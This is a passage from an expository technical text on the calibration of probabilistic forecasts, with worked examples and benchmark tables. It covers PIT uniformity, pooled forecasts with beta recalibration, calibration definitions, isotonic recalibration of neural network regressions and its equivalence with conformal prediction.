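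Overreaction to the day's information can go undetected in the same way. Suppose a forecaster issues N(m, 1), where m varies from day to day with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome follows N(0.8m, 0.96). The difference between the outcome and m has variance 0.04 + 0.96 = 1, so the PIT values are exactly uniform. But on a day with m = 2, the outcome falls below the forecast median 66% of the time. The forecaster should move the center of the distribution toward the long-run average, which no function of the probability levels can do.

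*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) shows that the problem can arise in operational weather ensembles. Forecasting centers often rely on a single check that compares the average variance of the members with the mean squared error of the ensemble mean. When the members vary too much from day to day, that check and the rank histogram can both indicate perfect reliability, even though the truth tends to lie among the least extreme members on days that differ clearly from the average. Dirkson and Buehner warn that tuning an ensemble until these diagnostics look right can make its forecasts worse.

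A common precaution is to divide the forecasts into groups, such as calm and stormy days, and draw a histogram for each. The overreacting forecaster would fail this check on days with large m. Each histogram is noisier because it contains fewer cases. Observations from neighboring places on the same day are also not independent, so the effective sample size can be much smaller than the number of ranks.

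### Sharpness subject to calibration

The four flat histograms led Gneiting and colleagues to propose maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. In the simulation, this rule selects the ideal forecaster. Both scores rank the forecasters in the same order as sharpness, from best to worst: ideal, Hamill's, unfocused, climatological.

Their study of wind speed at the Stateline wind energy center, on the border of Oregon and Washington, shows with real data why the second criterion matters. They compared three methods on 5,136 forecasts made two hours ahead. The simplest adds the 19 most recent forecasting errors to the latest wind speed to make a distribution. Its 90% intervals contained 89.2% of outcomes. The most elaborate, which also used data from other sites and switched between weather regimes, reached 88.4%. A user who looked only at coverage would have no reason to choose the better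 model.

The rule rests on the conjecture that ideal forecasts and the sharpest calibrated forecasts are the same, which is false if calibration means probabilistic calibration. For example, suppose the outcomes follow N(0,1) on one day and N(0,1/16) on another. For the first day a forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(0,1) and N(0,1/4), which is too narrow, and for the second day the same distribution with its scale halved, which is too wide. The PIT values pooled over the two days are uniform, so the forecaster is probabilistically calibrated. But the forecasts are sharper than the true distributions, with an average variance of 0.39 compared with 0.53.

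The conjecture therefore needs a stricter definition of calibration, and auto-calibration is strict enough to rule out this example. It requires outcomes to follow the stated distribution among all cases with the same forecast, so the forecast's variance equals the variance of the outcome given that forecast. By the law of total variance, this cannot be smaller on average than the variance given all available information. *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration* (2009) left open whether some weaker condition makes the ideal forecaster the only sharpest one.

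### Averaging forecasts and repairing the average

Weather services and economists often have several predictive distributions for the same quantity. The usual way to combine them is the linear pool, a weighted average of the CDFs:

F(y) = w₁F₁(y) + … + wₖFₖ(y),

with positive weights that add up to 1. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved for probabilities of yes-or-no events that such an average is miscalibrated even if every forecast in it is calibrated, unless the forecasts are identical. Suppose that two forecasters have different evidence for rain and each says 70%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would often say more than 70%, but the average stays at 70%.

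Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, extended the result to numerical outcomes with a short proof. Evaluating the average at the outcome shows that its PIT value is the same weighted average of the individual PIT values:

Z = w₁Z₁ + … + wₖZₖ.

A uniform variable has variance 1/12. The variance of a weighted average cannot exceed the largest variance among its parts, and equals it only if the parts are perfectly correlated. When the forecasts are calibrated but differ, the variance of Z, the PIT value of the averaged forecast, is therefore below 1/12. For example, it is 1/16 for two equally weighted forecasts whose PIT values have a correlation of 0.5. The averaged forecast's PIT values bunch in the middle of the range, so the forecast is too wide.

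The same arithmetic explains why averaging forecasts often helps in practice. Many individual forecasts are too narrow, and the width added by averaging offsets part of that error. If the individual forecasts are already wide enough, their average is too wide.

The remedy is a recalibration map on top of the average. The beta-transformed linear pool is

G(y) = B(w₁F₁(y) + … + wₖFₖ(y)),

where B is the CDF of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Fackler and King had used the same two-parameter family for commodity prices, but here the forecaster estimates the weights and the map together, by finding the values that give the best log score on past cases. If α and β are both 1, B is the identity and the result is the plain average. If they are equal and greater than 1, the map raises the density in the middle of the average and lowers it in the tails. With both at 1.467, a value from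 the temperature data below, the corrected 90% interval runs from the average's 9.4% quantile to its 90.6% quantile instead of from 5% to 95%.

Gneiting and Ranjan first tested the method on simulated data. The outcome was

Y = X₀ + X₁ + X₂ + 1.1X₃ + ε,

where all five terms on the right come from independent standard normal draws. Each of three forecasters knew X₀ and one of the other X values, and issued the correct distribution given that knowledge. The researchers fitted the combinations on 500 cases and tested them on 500 others. The three forecasts had PIT variances between 0.081 and 0.086, as calibrated forecasts should. Their average had a PIT variance of 0.066 and a typical standard deviation of 1.94, wider than any single forecast. After the beta correction the PIT variance was 0.084 and the typical standard deviation fell to 1.57.

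They also combined forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport and of daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index. The log scores in the table are for test cases, and lower is better. Daily returns are small numbers, so their forecast densities are far above 1 and their log scores are negative.

| Data | Test cases | Fitted α, β | Best single forecast | Average | Average with beta map |
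|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 500 | 1.49, 1.44 | 1.992 | 1.922 | 1.886 |
| Seattle temperature | 559 | 1.47, 1.47 | 2.041 | 2.010 | 1.960 |
| S&P 500 returns | 4,298 | 1.10, 1.08 | −3.458 | −3.469 | −3.470 |

For temperature, the forecasts came from eight runs of a regional weather model, each turned into a normal distribution with its own bias correction and standard deviation. Averaging the eight distributions gave a PIT variance of 0.057, and the beta map raised it to 0.072, so the corrected forecast was still somewhat too wide in the test period, as the individual forecasts were. Bayesian model averaging, which fits the weights and the width of the distributions jointly instead of correcting the average afterward, scored 1.963, almost the same as the beta-corrected average.

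For stock returns, one model tracked changing volatility and the other tracked a small predictable movement in the mean. The map gained only 0.001 per forecast. A single model with both features scored −3.473, better than any combination of the two separate forecasts.

The simulation has a similar limit, which can be calculated because its formula is known. A forecaster who saw only the three distributions and combined them optimally would have an expected log score of about 1.78. The beta map closes roughly a quarter of the distance from the average's score to that value. It cannot move the center of the forecast far enough. If all three forecasts center on 1, the best combination centers on 1.52, because each forecaster has separate evidence that the outcome is high. The average stays centered on 1, and the beta map mostly narrows it around that point.

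Gneiting and Ranjan note that the beta map can also correct a single forecast. Its advantage is that it has only two parameters, which are easy to estimate. With few past cases, though, estimating even two can do more harm than good, and the plain average may be the better choice.

### Auto-calibration and the weaker definitions

By 2013, the counterexamples had made it clear that "calibrated" needed several definitions. Tsyplakov had introduced the name auto-calibration in 2011 for the strictest of them. In symbols, the condition is

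P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y,

where conditioning on F means looking only at cases with that exact predictive distribution. The ideal forecaster satisfies it. So does the climatological forecaster, who issues a single distribution that outcomes do follow. Auto-calibration therefore means that users can take a forecast at face value, and it does not mean that the forecaster has used all the available information.

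Auto-calibration implies marginal as well as probabilistic calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan conjectured that it is stronger than the two together but had no example to prove it. Gneiting and Resin supplied one. The outcome is low, middle or high, and the forecaster issues each of these three forecasts equally often:

| Forecast probabilities (low, middle, high) | True probabilities |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
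| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Each outcome happens a third of the time and has an average forecast probability of a third, so the forecasts are marginally calibrated. The randomized PIT values are also uniform, so a map learned from them would leave all three forecasts unchanged. But when the forecaster gives the middle outcome a 50% chance, it happens 80% of the time.

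Resin and colleagues set out the 2026 form of the hierarchy, which includes conditions between auto-calibration and the averages that group the cases by one feature of the forecast.

| Definition | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Among cases with the same forecast distribution, outcomes follow that distribution |
| Conditional quantile calibration | Among cases whose forecast quantile at level τ has the same value, a share τ of outcomes fall below it |
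| Threshold calibration | Among cases with the same forecast probability of at most t, outcomes of at most t happen with that probability |
| Probabilistic calibration | PIT values are uniform over all cases |
| Marginal calibration | The average forecast CDF matches the CDF of all outcomes |

Resin and colleagues use "quantile calibration" for the conditional property in the second row, not for probabilistic calibration. The overreacting forecaster is probabilistically calibrated, since its PIT values are uniform, but it is not quantile calibrated in their sense. When its median is 2, 66% of outcomes fall below the median.

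For continuous forecasts that all cover the same range, and under one technical assumption, Gneiting and Resin prove that the conditions in the second and third rows are equivalent and imply both conditions below them. Neither of the last two implies the other. The equivalences fail for outcomes with only a few possible values, where a forecast can satisfy the second row's condition and still have nonuniform PIT values.

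Stronger conditions are also harder to check. A single histogram is enough to test probabilistic calibration, but the conditional versions need a separate plot for each quantile level or threshold. Auto-calibration is "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" for numerical outcomes, according to Resin and colleagues, because a forecaster seldom issues exactly the same distribution twice. Methods that aim for it therefore have to group similar forecasts or assume how the error varies between them.

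Gneiting and Ranjan prove that for yes-or-no events, unlike numerical outcomes, probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration are the same condition. The forecast is a single probability, so a forecaster can collect all the cases with a stated 70% and count how often the event happened. Replacing each stated probability with its observed frequency therefore achieves auto-calibration, the strictest standard, given enough data. For a numerical outcome, the map R replaces levels of the CDF in the same way, but each level mixes cases from many different distributions, so only the average coverage over them is sure to be correct.

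## Calibrated regression for neural networks, 2018

Machine learning researchers had long replaced stated probabilities with observed frequencies for yes-or-no predictions. John Platt devised their best-known method, Platt scaling, in 1999 for the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and outputs each case's distance from it rather than a probability. He fitted an S-shaped curve that turns the distance into the observed frequency of the class. Other researchers used isotonic regression instead. Dheur and Ben Taieb recount that interest grew after Chuan Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that common neural networks for images and text were miscalibrated.

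Kuleshov and colleagues extended the idea to regression, the prediction of a number, mainly to correct the forecasts of Bayesian neural networks. These networks treat their weights as uncertain and so produce a predictive distribution. Computing that distribution exactly is impractical, so practitioners approximate it. One method, dropout, runs the network many times with a random part switched off each time, then forecasts a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the outputs. The resulting intervals often miss far more outcomes than they should. Unlike other remedies, which changed the model itself, a recalibration map needs only the model's forecasts.

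### Relation to the earlier work

Platt scaling estimates how often an event happens when the classifier gives it a particular score. For regression, Kuleshov and colleagues estimate how often outcomes fall below the forecast's p-quantile, for each level p. The analogy is imperfect because the estimate at each level pools cases with different forecasts, and later researchers objected that calibration in this sense is too weak a standard.

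This is the map R that Keiller and Littlewood had estimated for software failures and Fackler and King for commodity prices. Diebold and colleagues called the correction "calibration" and suggested the empirical CDF as the estimate. Kuleshov and colleagues cite Dawid and Gneiting on judging forecasts, but none of the work on software failures, commodity prices or exchange rates. Hamill and Colucci's reweighting needs only the ranks of past observations, so it is an exception to Kuleshov and colleagues' claim that calibration methods from weather forecasting are specialized and hard to apply elsewhere.

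Diebold and colleagues wanted to recover the true distribution of every outcome. Kuleshov and colleagues promise only correct average coverage, so they need only enough independent cases from one source. They also showed machine learning researchers that the correction works on any model that outputs a distribution. Wessel and Allen call the method "widely used", and *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) refers to "Kuleshov-style isotonic recalibration".

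### The algorithm on ten forecasts

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each case in the calibration set, compute the PIT value, F(y).
2. Pair each PIT value with its empirical frequency, the share of all the PIT values that are no larger.
3. Fit a non-decreasing function R to these pairs by isotonic regression.
4. For a new forecast F, issue R(F(y)).

Suppose a model has made ten normal forecasts of a shop's daily sales. On one day it forecast N(120, 10²) and the shop sold 108 units, so that day's PIT value is Φ(−1.2) ≈ 0.12. The ten PIT values are 0.41, 0.99, 0.04, 0.77, 0.12, 0.97, 0.58, 0.02, 0.93 and 0.23. Sorting them makes the second step easy.

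| PIT value | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical frequency | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Only five of the ten values lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the model's central 80% intervals contained half of the outcomes.

The next forecast is N(100, 10²), whose uncorrected 80% interval runs from 87.2 to 112.8. In the table, the map reaches 0.1 at level 0.02 and 0.9 at level 0.97. The corrected interval therefore runs from the forecast's 0.02 quantile, 79.5, to its 0.97 quantile, 118.8, and is about one and a half times as wide as the uncorrected one. Eight of the ten past PIT values lie above 0.02 and no higher than 0.97, as they should for an 80% interval. With only ten cases, though, each end of the interval depends on a single past day.

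### Why isotonic regression reduces to counting

The third step changes nothing in this example. Isotonic regression averages neighboring targets that are out of order. This is useful in classification because the targets are zeros and ones. If a case with a stated probability of 0.3 turns out to be a yes and a case with 0.4 turns out to be a no, the fit assigns both 0.5.

In the regression algorithm, the targets are cumulative counts, which never decrease as the PIT value rises. There is therefore nothing to average, and the best fit passes through every point, as Utpala and Rai (2020) observed in *Quantile Regularization*. The fitted map equals the empirical CDF at every PIT value in the calibration set, so a user can compute those values by counting, without running the regression. This map is the same as the u-plot that software researchers drew in the 1980s.

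The squared error does not determine the map between the points. Utpala and Rai describe the map as piecewise linear, while *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) describes isotonic regression as fitting a piecewise constant function. The choice hardly affects intervals when there are many cases, but it does affect densities. With a piecewise constant map, the corrected forecast has jumps and no density. A piecewise linear map gives a density that changes abruptly at each past PIT value, which worsened the log scores in Chan's tests.

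The ends of the range cause another problem. In the example, the map reaches 1 at a PIT value of 0.99, so the corrected forecast gives zero probability to sales above 123.3, the old 99% quantile. Larger sales would make the log score infinite. Dheur and Ben Taieb also consider a version that avoids this by giving the k-th smallest of N PIT values the height k/(N + 1), so the map reaches 1 only at the end of the range. Keiller and Littlewood's joined-up map is built the same way. On the ten PIT values, this version puts the 10% quantile at the old level 0.022 and the 90% quantile at 0.988, so the 80% interval for the next day runs from 79.9 to 122.6.

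### Recalibrating a raw score

Platt scaling takes a distance as input instead of a probability, and Kuleshov and colleagues point out that their map can do the same. Steps 1 and 2 only need a number that increases with y. The simplest choice is the distance from a point forecast, y − μ(x), where μ(x) is the single value that an ordinary regression model predicts from the inputs x. The map is then the CDF of past errors, and the corrected probability that the outcome is at most y is the share of past errors no larger than y − μ(x). This turns a model that predicts only single values into one that gives a predictive distribution with the right average coverage. The simplest wind speed method in the Stateline study works the same way.

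The drawback is that every interval has the same width. A better score divides the error by the standard deviation the model predicts for each case, giving (y − μ(x))/σ(x). Intervals are then wider wherever the model expects larger errors. If the sales forecast in the example had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the corrected 80% interval would be 58.9 to 137.6, twice as wide as before, whereas the distance score would leave the width unchanged.

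For normal forecasts, this second score gives the same result as the PIT value, Φ((y − μ(x))/σ(x)). Since Φ is increasing, it leaves the order of the cases unchanged, and counting depends only on that order. The corrected forecast therefore doesn't rely on the assumption of a normal shape and depends on the model only through μ(x) and σ(x). Kuleshov and colleagues conclude that confidence estimates do not require a fully probabilistic model. A richer model helps by indicating which cases are more uncertain, which the map can use to produce sharper forecasts.

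### Eight benchmark datasets

Kuleshov and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets from the repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI), with between 194 and 8,192 examples each. They trained on a random 75% of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged over five such splits. They measured the calibration error, which is the sum over several levels of the squared gap between nominal and empirical frequency:

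(p₁ − p̂₁)² + … + (pₘ − p̂ₘ)².

They recalibrated two models: a Bayesian linear regression and a network with two hidden layers that used dropout. For comparison, they also trained two methods from 2017. Concrete dropout learns the dropout rate instead of fixing it in advance. The deep ensemble averages the predictive distributions of five networks. Lower values are better throughout the table.

| Dataset | Linear regression, before → after | Neural network, before → after | Concrete dropout | Deep ensemble |
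|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 0.053 → 0.057 | 0.102 → 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.087 |
| auto | 0.175 → 0.029 | 0.205 → 0.017 | 0.103 | 0.242 |
| crime | 0.030 → 0.016 | 0.070 → 0.015 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| kinematics | 0.024 → 0.006 | 0.043 → 0.016 | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| stocks | 0.163 → 0.052 | 0.183 → 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.229 |
| cpu | 0.074 → 0.025 | 0.163 → 0.065 | 0.166 | 0.147 |
| bank | 0.073 → 0.083 | 0.134 → 0.057 | 0.177 | 0.126 |
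| wine | 0.024 → 0.022 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.207 | 0.096 |

The neural network improved on all eight datasets, and its average error fell by about three-quarters. If the levels are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the typical gap between nominal and empirical frequency on the auto dataset shrank from about 0.15 to 0.04.

Recalibration reduced linear regression's calibration error on six datasets and increased it slightly on mpg and bank, by 0.004 and 0.010. These increases may be due to chance. With n test cases, even a perfect forecaster has an expected error of 1.65/n at those nine levels, or about 0.034 when the test set is a quarter of the smallest dataset. Kuleshov and colleagues report no standard errors that would settle the matter.

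The recalibrated network also had a lower error than the other two methods on every dataset. This comparison favors the map, because the researchers did not recalibrate the other methods. Both produce predictive distributions, so the same four steps would have applied to them. The results show that a map can calibrate an ordinary network better than these two training methods do, but not which model would be best after recalibration.

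A second weakness is the choice of calibration data. The paper recommends using a separate calibration set. If data are scarce, it recommends splitting them into K parts, training K models that each leave out one part for calibration, and averaging the models' outputs. In the experiments, however, the researchers fitted the map on the training data and reported seeing no significant overfitting.

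Utpala and Rai had less success when they tested isotonic recalibration on ten datasets. They describe the 2018 method as learning its map from the training data. Recalibration increased the calibration error on five of the datasets for networks with dropout and on seven for deep ensembles. With ensembles, the error rose from 8.2% to 34.0% on Boston Housing, which has 506 examples, but fell from 6.6% to 0.07% on a set of more than 500,000 songs. Utpala and Rai attribute the increases to overfitting on small datasets.

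### Images, groceries and inventory

The remaining experiments in the 2018 paper used larger problems. One was depth estimation, in which a network predicts how far each pixel of a photograph was from the camera. Kuleshov and colleagues fit one map to all the pixels of the Make3D training images, which reduced the test error from 0.055 to 0.024. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar errors, so the pooled pixels provide less evidence than the same number of independent pixels would.

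The paper also forecasts daily sales of the most popular item in four stores of Corporación Favorita, a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, learned from sales between January 2014 and May 2016 and predicted the rest of 2016. Its typical error was 17% to 22% of actual sales. The uncorrected 90% intervals missed most outcomes, and the recalibrated ones contained about 90%. Both rival methods were better calibrated than the original network, but only the recalibrated network's coverage came close to the nominal levels. The paper's guarantee does not cover this test, because daily sales are not independent draws from one distribution.

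A simulated stock manager then used the sales forecasts to place orders. It could order packs of 12 on three days a week, and unsold units spoiled after five days. Each unit cost $1.29 and sold for $1.99. A planning algorithm chose the orders with the highest expected profit over the next 14 days under the forecasts. Average profit per store was $61,690 with the recalibrated network, $60,894 with the deep ensemble and $60,082 with concrete dropout.

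These gains of 1.3% and 2.7% are weak evidence for the effect of recalibration, because the table of profits does not include the same network without the map. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison on the chain's 100 best-selling items. The simulated manager received a penalty of one for every unit that spoiled and every unit that customers wanted but could not buy.

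| Forecasts behind the orders | Units wasted | Units short | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with map | 7,466 | 9,327 | 16,793 |
| Same network without map | 3,148 | 17,358 | 20,506 |
| Fixed rule: stock 1.5 times expected demand | 13,699 | 11,817 | 25,516 |

Recalibration reduced the penalty by 18%. Without the map, the manager ordered too little, and shortages were far more common than food waste, although both carried the same penalty. The corrected forecasts led to larger orders, which increased waste but cut shortages almost in half.

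Malik and colleagues also tested the map on an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns only the reward of the one it picked. It picks the option whose predicted reward has the highest upper quantile, so miscalibrated quantiles can lead to poor choices. On simulated data that fit the algorithm's linear model, the total reward was 1,210 with or without the map. On four real datasets, where the linear model was only an approximation, the map increased rewards. The largest gain was on census data, from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200.

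### When quantiles and sharpness get worse

Kuleshov and colleagues write that recalibration preserves the accuracy of a model's point forecasts, and that the median or any other quantile becomes worse only if there are too few calibration cases or the data distribution shifts. Recalibration can reduce sharpness, however. If the original model underestimated its uncertainty, its intervals were too tight, and correcting them makes the forecasts less sharp. Gneiting's rule is to maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Kuleshov and colleagues reverse this order by starting with a trained model and then improving its calibration.

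Their claim about quantiles is right for coverage but not for the size of the errors. Suppose that on half of all days the forecast is N(0,1) and outcomes follow N(1,1), while on the other half the forecast is N(0,10²), which is correct. Overall, 33% of outcomes fall below the forecast median. To raise this to 50%, the map replaces every median with the original 69% quantile, which is 0.5 on the first kind of day and 5 on the second. This reduces the error slightly on the first kind of day but increases it more on the second, so the mean absolute error rises from 4.57 to 4.93, even with unlimited data and no distribution shift. Malik and colleagues note that when forecasts come from different families of distributions, the map can also produce intervals that are calibrated but diffuse.

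The map can also make predictions worse in practice. *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation* (Kuleshov and Deshpande, 2021) compared the 2018 method with newer ones on eight UCI datasets. It set aside 15% of the training data, up to 500 cases, for recalibration, which is fewer than 30 cases for the smallest dataset. With Bayesian linear regression and Bayesian networks, the 2018 map left the average pinball loss unchanged or slightly lower on every dataset. With deep ensembles, it raised the loss on five of the eight. On mpg, the loss rose from 3.55 to 5.20 and the mean absolute error from 7.66 to 11.8. These ensembles were poor models even before recalibration, since linear regression had a mean absolute error of 2.45 on the same data.

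## Held-out data, exchangeability and conformal prediction, 2017–2025

Kuleshov and colleagues advised fitting the map on cases not used to train the model, but used the training data in their own experiments. The choice matters most for flexible models, whose errors are smaller on the training cases than on new ones. The training PIT values can then bunch in the middle even when the forecasts are too narrow for new cases, and a map fitted to them narrows intervals that it should widen.

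### Fitting the map on the training data

Suppose a linear regression estimates 500 coefficients from 1,000 cases with normally distributed inputs. The outcome noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecaster, who knows this, issues normal forecasts with that standard deviation. Least squares pulls the fit toward the training outcomes, so the training errors have a standard deviation of only √(1 − 500/1,000) = 0.71. On new cases, errors in the coefficients add to the noise, and the standard deviation is 1.41.

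The uncorrected 90% interval, ±1.64 around the prediction, contains about 75% of new outcomes. The training PIT values form a hump, as they would if the forecasts were too wide, so the map shrinks the interval to ±1.16, which contains only 59%. An interval of ±2.33 would contain 90%. Estimating the standard deviation from the training errors instead would make the training PIT values uniform, and the map would leave the resulting interval of ±1.16 unchanged. Either way, the corrected interval matches the spread of the training errors.

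Wessel and Allen measured how much this matters on ten benchmark datasets, using Bayesian linear regression and neural networks with dropout. They compared fitting the model and the map on the same 75% of the data with holding out 30% of those cases, up to 2,000, for the map and training the model on the rest. The table gives the calibration error on the test data after recalibration, multiplied by 100. The error is the same sum of squared gaps that Kuleshov and colleagues used, and lower is better.

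| Dataset | Cases | Linear regression, map from training data | Linear regression, map from held-out data | Network, map from training data | Network, map from held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| energy | 768 | 0.96 | 1.45 | 0.76 | 1.29 |
| airfoil | 1,503 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ames | 2,930 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 8.00 | 0.41 |
| bank | 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| kinematics | 8,192 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
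| puma8NH | 8,192 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| power | 9,568 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| elevators | 16,599 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| superconductivity | 21,263 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| protein | 45,730 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Held-out fitting was slightly worse in 16 of the 20 comparisons, probably because it leaves fewer cases for estimating the map. Estimating the map from N cases adds about 1.65/N to this error, so reducing N from about 34,000 to 2,000 on the protein data should increase the error by up to 0.08 in the table's units. The actual increases were 0.04 and 0.05.

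The exception is the network on the ames data, a set of house sales. Its typical gap between nominal and empirical frequency was about 9 percentage points with a map fitted on the training data, compared with 2 points with a map fitted on held-out data. Fitting on the training data therefore brought a small gain in most cases and a large loss in one, and the user could not have told from the training PIT values which to expect.

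Fitting the recalibration map on the training data sometimes works well. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows*, recalibrated a model that generates pictures of animal faces. They had no separate calibration set, so they used the 14,630 training images. On the test images, the average gap between the CDF of the PIT values and the diagonal, which cannot exceed 0.5, fell from 0.47 to 0.009, so the model must have been miscalibrated in much the same way on both sets.

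### The rank argument

A separate calibration set also allows a proof that holds for a finite number of cases. The earlier proof that R(F(y)) is calibrated assumed that the forecaster knows R exactly, while the new one uses only ranks.

Suppose the forecaster trains the model on other data and then computes the PIT values of N calibration cases. The next case has PIT value Z. If all N + 1 cases are exchangeable, so are their PIT values, because the same fixed model turns each case into a number. Leaving ties aside, every ordering of the N + 1 values is then equally likely, so Z has probability 1/(N + 1) of taking each rank from smallest to largest.

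To correct the quantile at level α, let k = ⌈(N + 1)α⌉, which is (N + 1)α rounded up to a whole number, and let Z₍ₖ₎ be the k-th smallest calibration value. The corrected quantile is the model's own quantile at level Z₍ₖ₎. The new outcome falls at or below it exactly when Z ≤ Z₍ₖ₎, which means that Z is among the k smallest of the N + 1 values. Hence

P(Y ≤ corrected quantile) = k/(N + 1) = ⌈(N + 1)α⌉/(N + 1).

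The coverage of the corrected α quantile is at least α and exceeds it by less than 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of calibration cases. With 100 cases, the corrected 90% quantile has a coverage of 91/101, or 90.1%. The result holds however bad the model is, because the proof does not depend on the shape of its forecasts.

The earlier example of ten sales forecasts shows why the "+ 1" matters. Plain counting gave an 80% interval from the smallest past PIT value, 0.02, to the ninth smallest, 0.97. Eight of the ten past values lie above 0.02 and no higher than 0.97, but the new one does so only if it ranks 2nd to 9th among all 11 values, which has probability 8/11, or 73%. Moving the upper end to the largest past value, 0.99, raises the probability to 9/11, or 82%, and widens the next day's interval from 79.5–118.8 to 79.5–123.3. For the lower end of an interval, the forecaster should round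 the rank down, because rounding up would move that end inward.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes exchangeability as a much weaker assumption than others common in nonparametric statistics, such as a smooth distribution. But exchangeability can fail in ways that are easy to miss. In the depth experiment of Kuleshov and colleagues, for example, a pixel from a new photograph is not exchangeable with the calibration pixels, because pixels from one photograph tend to share errors. Exchangeability also fails for forecasts made over time whenever the model's errors change.

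The model must also stay fixed once the forecaster looks at the calibration cases. Someone who trains several networks and keeps the one that does best on the calibration set has partly fitted the model to those cases. The same problem arises with the validation set, which researchers use to decide when to stop training. Dheur and Ben Taieb's 2025 study fitted the map on the validation set for 29 tabular datasets to avoid setting aside more data. The guarantee no longer held, but calibration still improved.

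### The equivalence with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators set out in a 2005 book, applies the rank argument to any score. The forecaster chooses a score that compares an outcome with the model's prediction and computes it for the calibration cases. The prediction set for a new case contains every value y whose score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score. Using the absolute error of a point forecast as the score gives a symmetric interval around the forecast. Using the PIT value, which increases with y, gives a left interval, containing every value up to some limit.

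Dheur and Ben Taieb proved in their 2023 study that these left intervals are the same as recalibration with the map

φ(p) = (number of calibration PIT values ≤ p)/(N + 1).

The usual empirical CDF divides by N, whereas φ divides by N + 1. The corrected quantile at level α is the model's quantile at the smallest p for which φ(p) reaches α. At that p, the number of Zᵢ ≤ p must reach (N + 1)α, and since it is a whole number, it must reach k = ⌈(N + 1)α⌉. This first happens at p = Z₍ₖ₎, so the corrected quantile is the model's quantile at level Z₍ₖ₎, which is also the upper end of the conformal interval. Dheur and Ben Taieb suggest that this equivalence explains why post-hoc maps gave better calibration in their 57-dataset comparison than penalties applied during training.

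The conformal side of the equivalence is the method in *Distributional conformal prediction* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019), which uses PIT values instead of ordinary regression errors because the typical size of an error can depend on the inputs. If wind speeds are harder to predict on stormy days, an error limit that is right on average is too tight on those days. The PIT values of a correct model are uniform whatever the inputs, so a single limit on them suits every day. If the model is wrong, this advantage is lost but the average coverage remains. Chernozhukov and colleagues say in the version published in 2021 that the average coverage also holds for overfitted models.

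### Smooth maps and randomized maps

The map φ is a step function, so the corrected forecast has no density and no log score. Smoothing the steps gives a density but loses the exact formula, which holds because the event Z ≤ Z₍ₖ₎ depends only on ranks, and ranks have a known distribution. A smooth map places the corrected quantile between two neighboring PIT values. The probability that the new value falls below it then depends on how the values are distributed inside the gap, which ranks do not determine.

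*Modular Conformal Calibration* (Marx, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) bounds the calibration error that remains after recalibration. It describes recalibration as three separate choices: a model, a score that increases with y, and a rule for drawing a non-decreasing curve through the ranked calibration scores. If the curve's height at the i-th smallest score is always within λ/(N + 1) of i/(N + 1), the corrected probabilities are wrong by at most (1 + λ)/(N + 1) at every level. The joined-up map passes exactly through the heights i/(N + 1), so λ is 0 and the bound is 1/(N + 1), or about 0.5 percentage points with 200 cases. Marx and colleagues apply this bound to the 2018 algorithm, which had been published without one. The rank argument gives the same bound for plain counting.

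Heavier smoothing can introduce a larger error. Dheur and Ben Taieb's kernel map replaces each step with an S-shaped curve about 0.01 wide, which gives a smooth density. When the PIT values are uniform, their formula gives about ln 2/100 = 0.007 at p = 0, where it should give 0. This error of 0.7 percentage points does not shrink as N grows, whereas the bound on the joined-up map's error is 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases.

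A 2020 method by Vovk and others removes the error entirely by drawing a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1, and using the height (i + U)/(N + 1) between the i-th score and the next. The resulting forecast is exactly calibrated, but it depends on a random draw and still has no density.

This exactness made no visible difference in the experiments of Marx and colleagues. They used 60% of each of 17 datasets for training, 20% for fitting the map and 20% for testing, and compared randomized, joined-up and smooth maps. After recalibration, every type of model had an average calibration error below 0.007. The models differed mainly in sharpness. The average width of recalibrated 95% intervals was 1.63 for networks that predicted ten quantiles and 1.85 for networks that predicted a mean and a standard deviation. Since recalibration fixes the average coverage of almost any model, the choice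 of model matters mainly for other properties, such as sharpness.

### Bands of distributions

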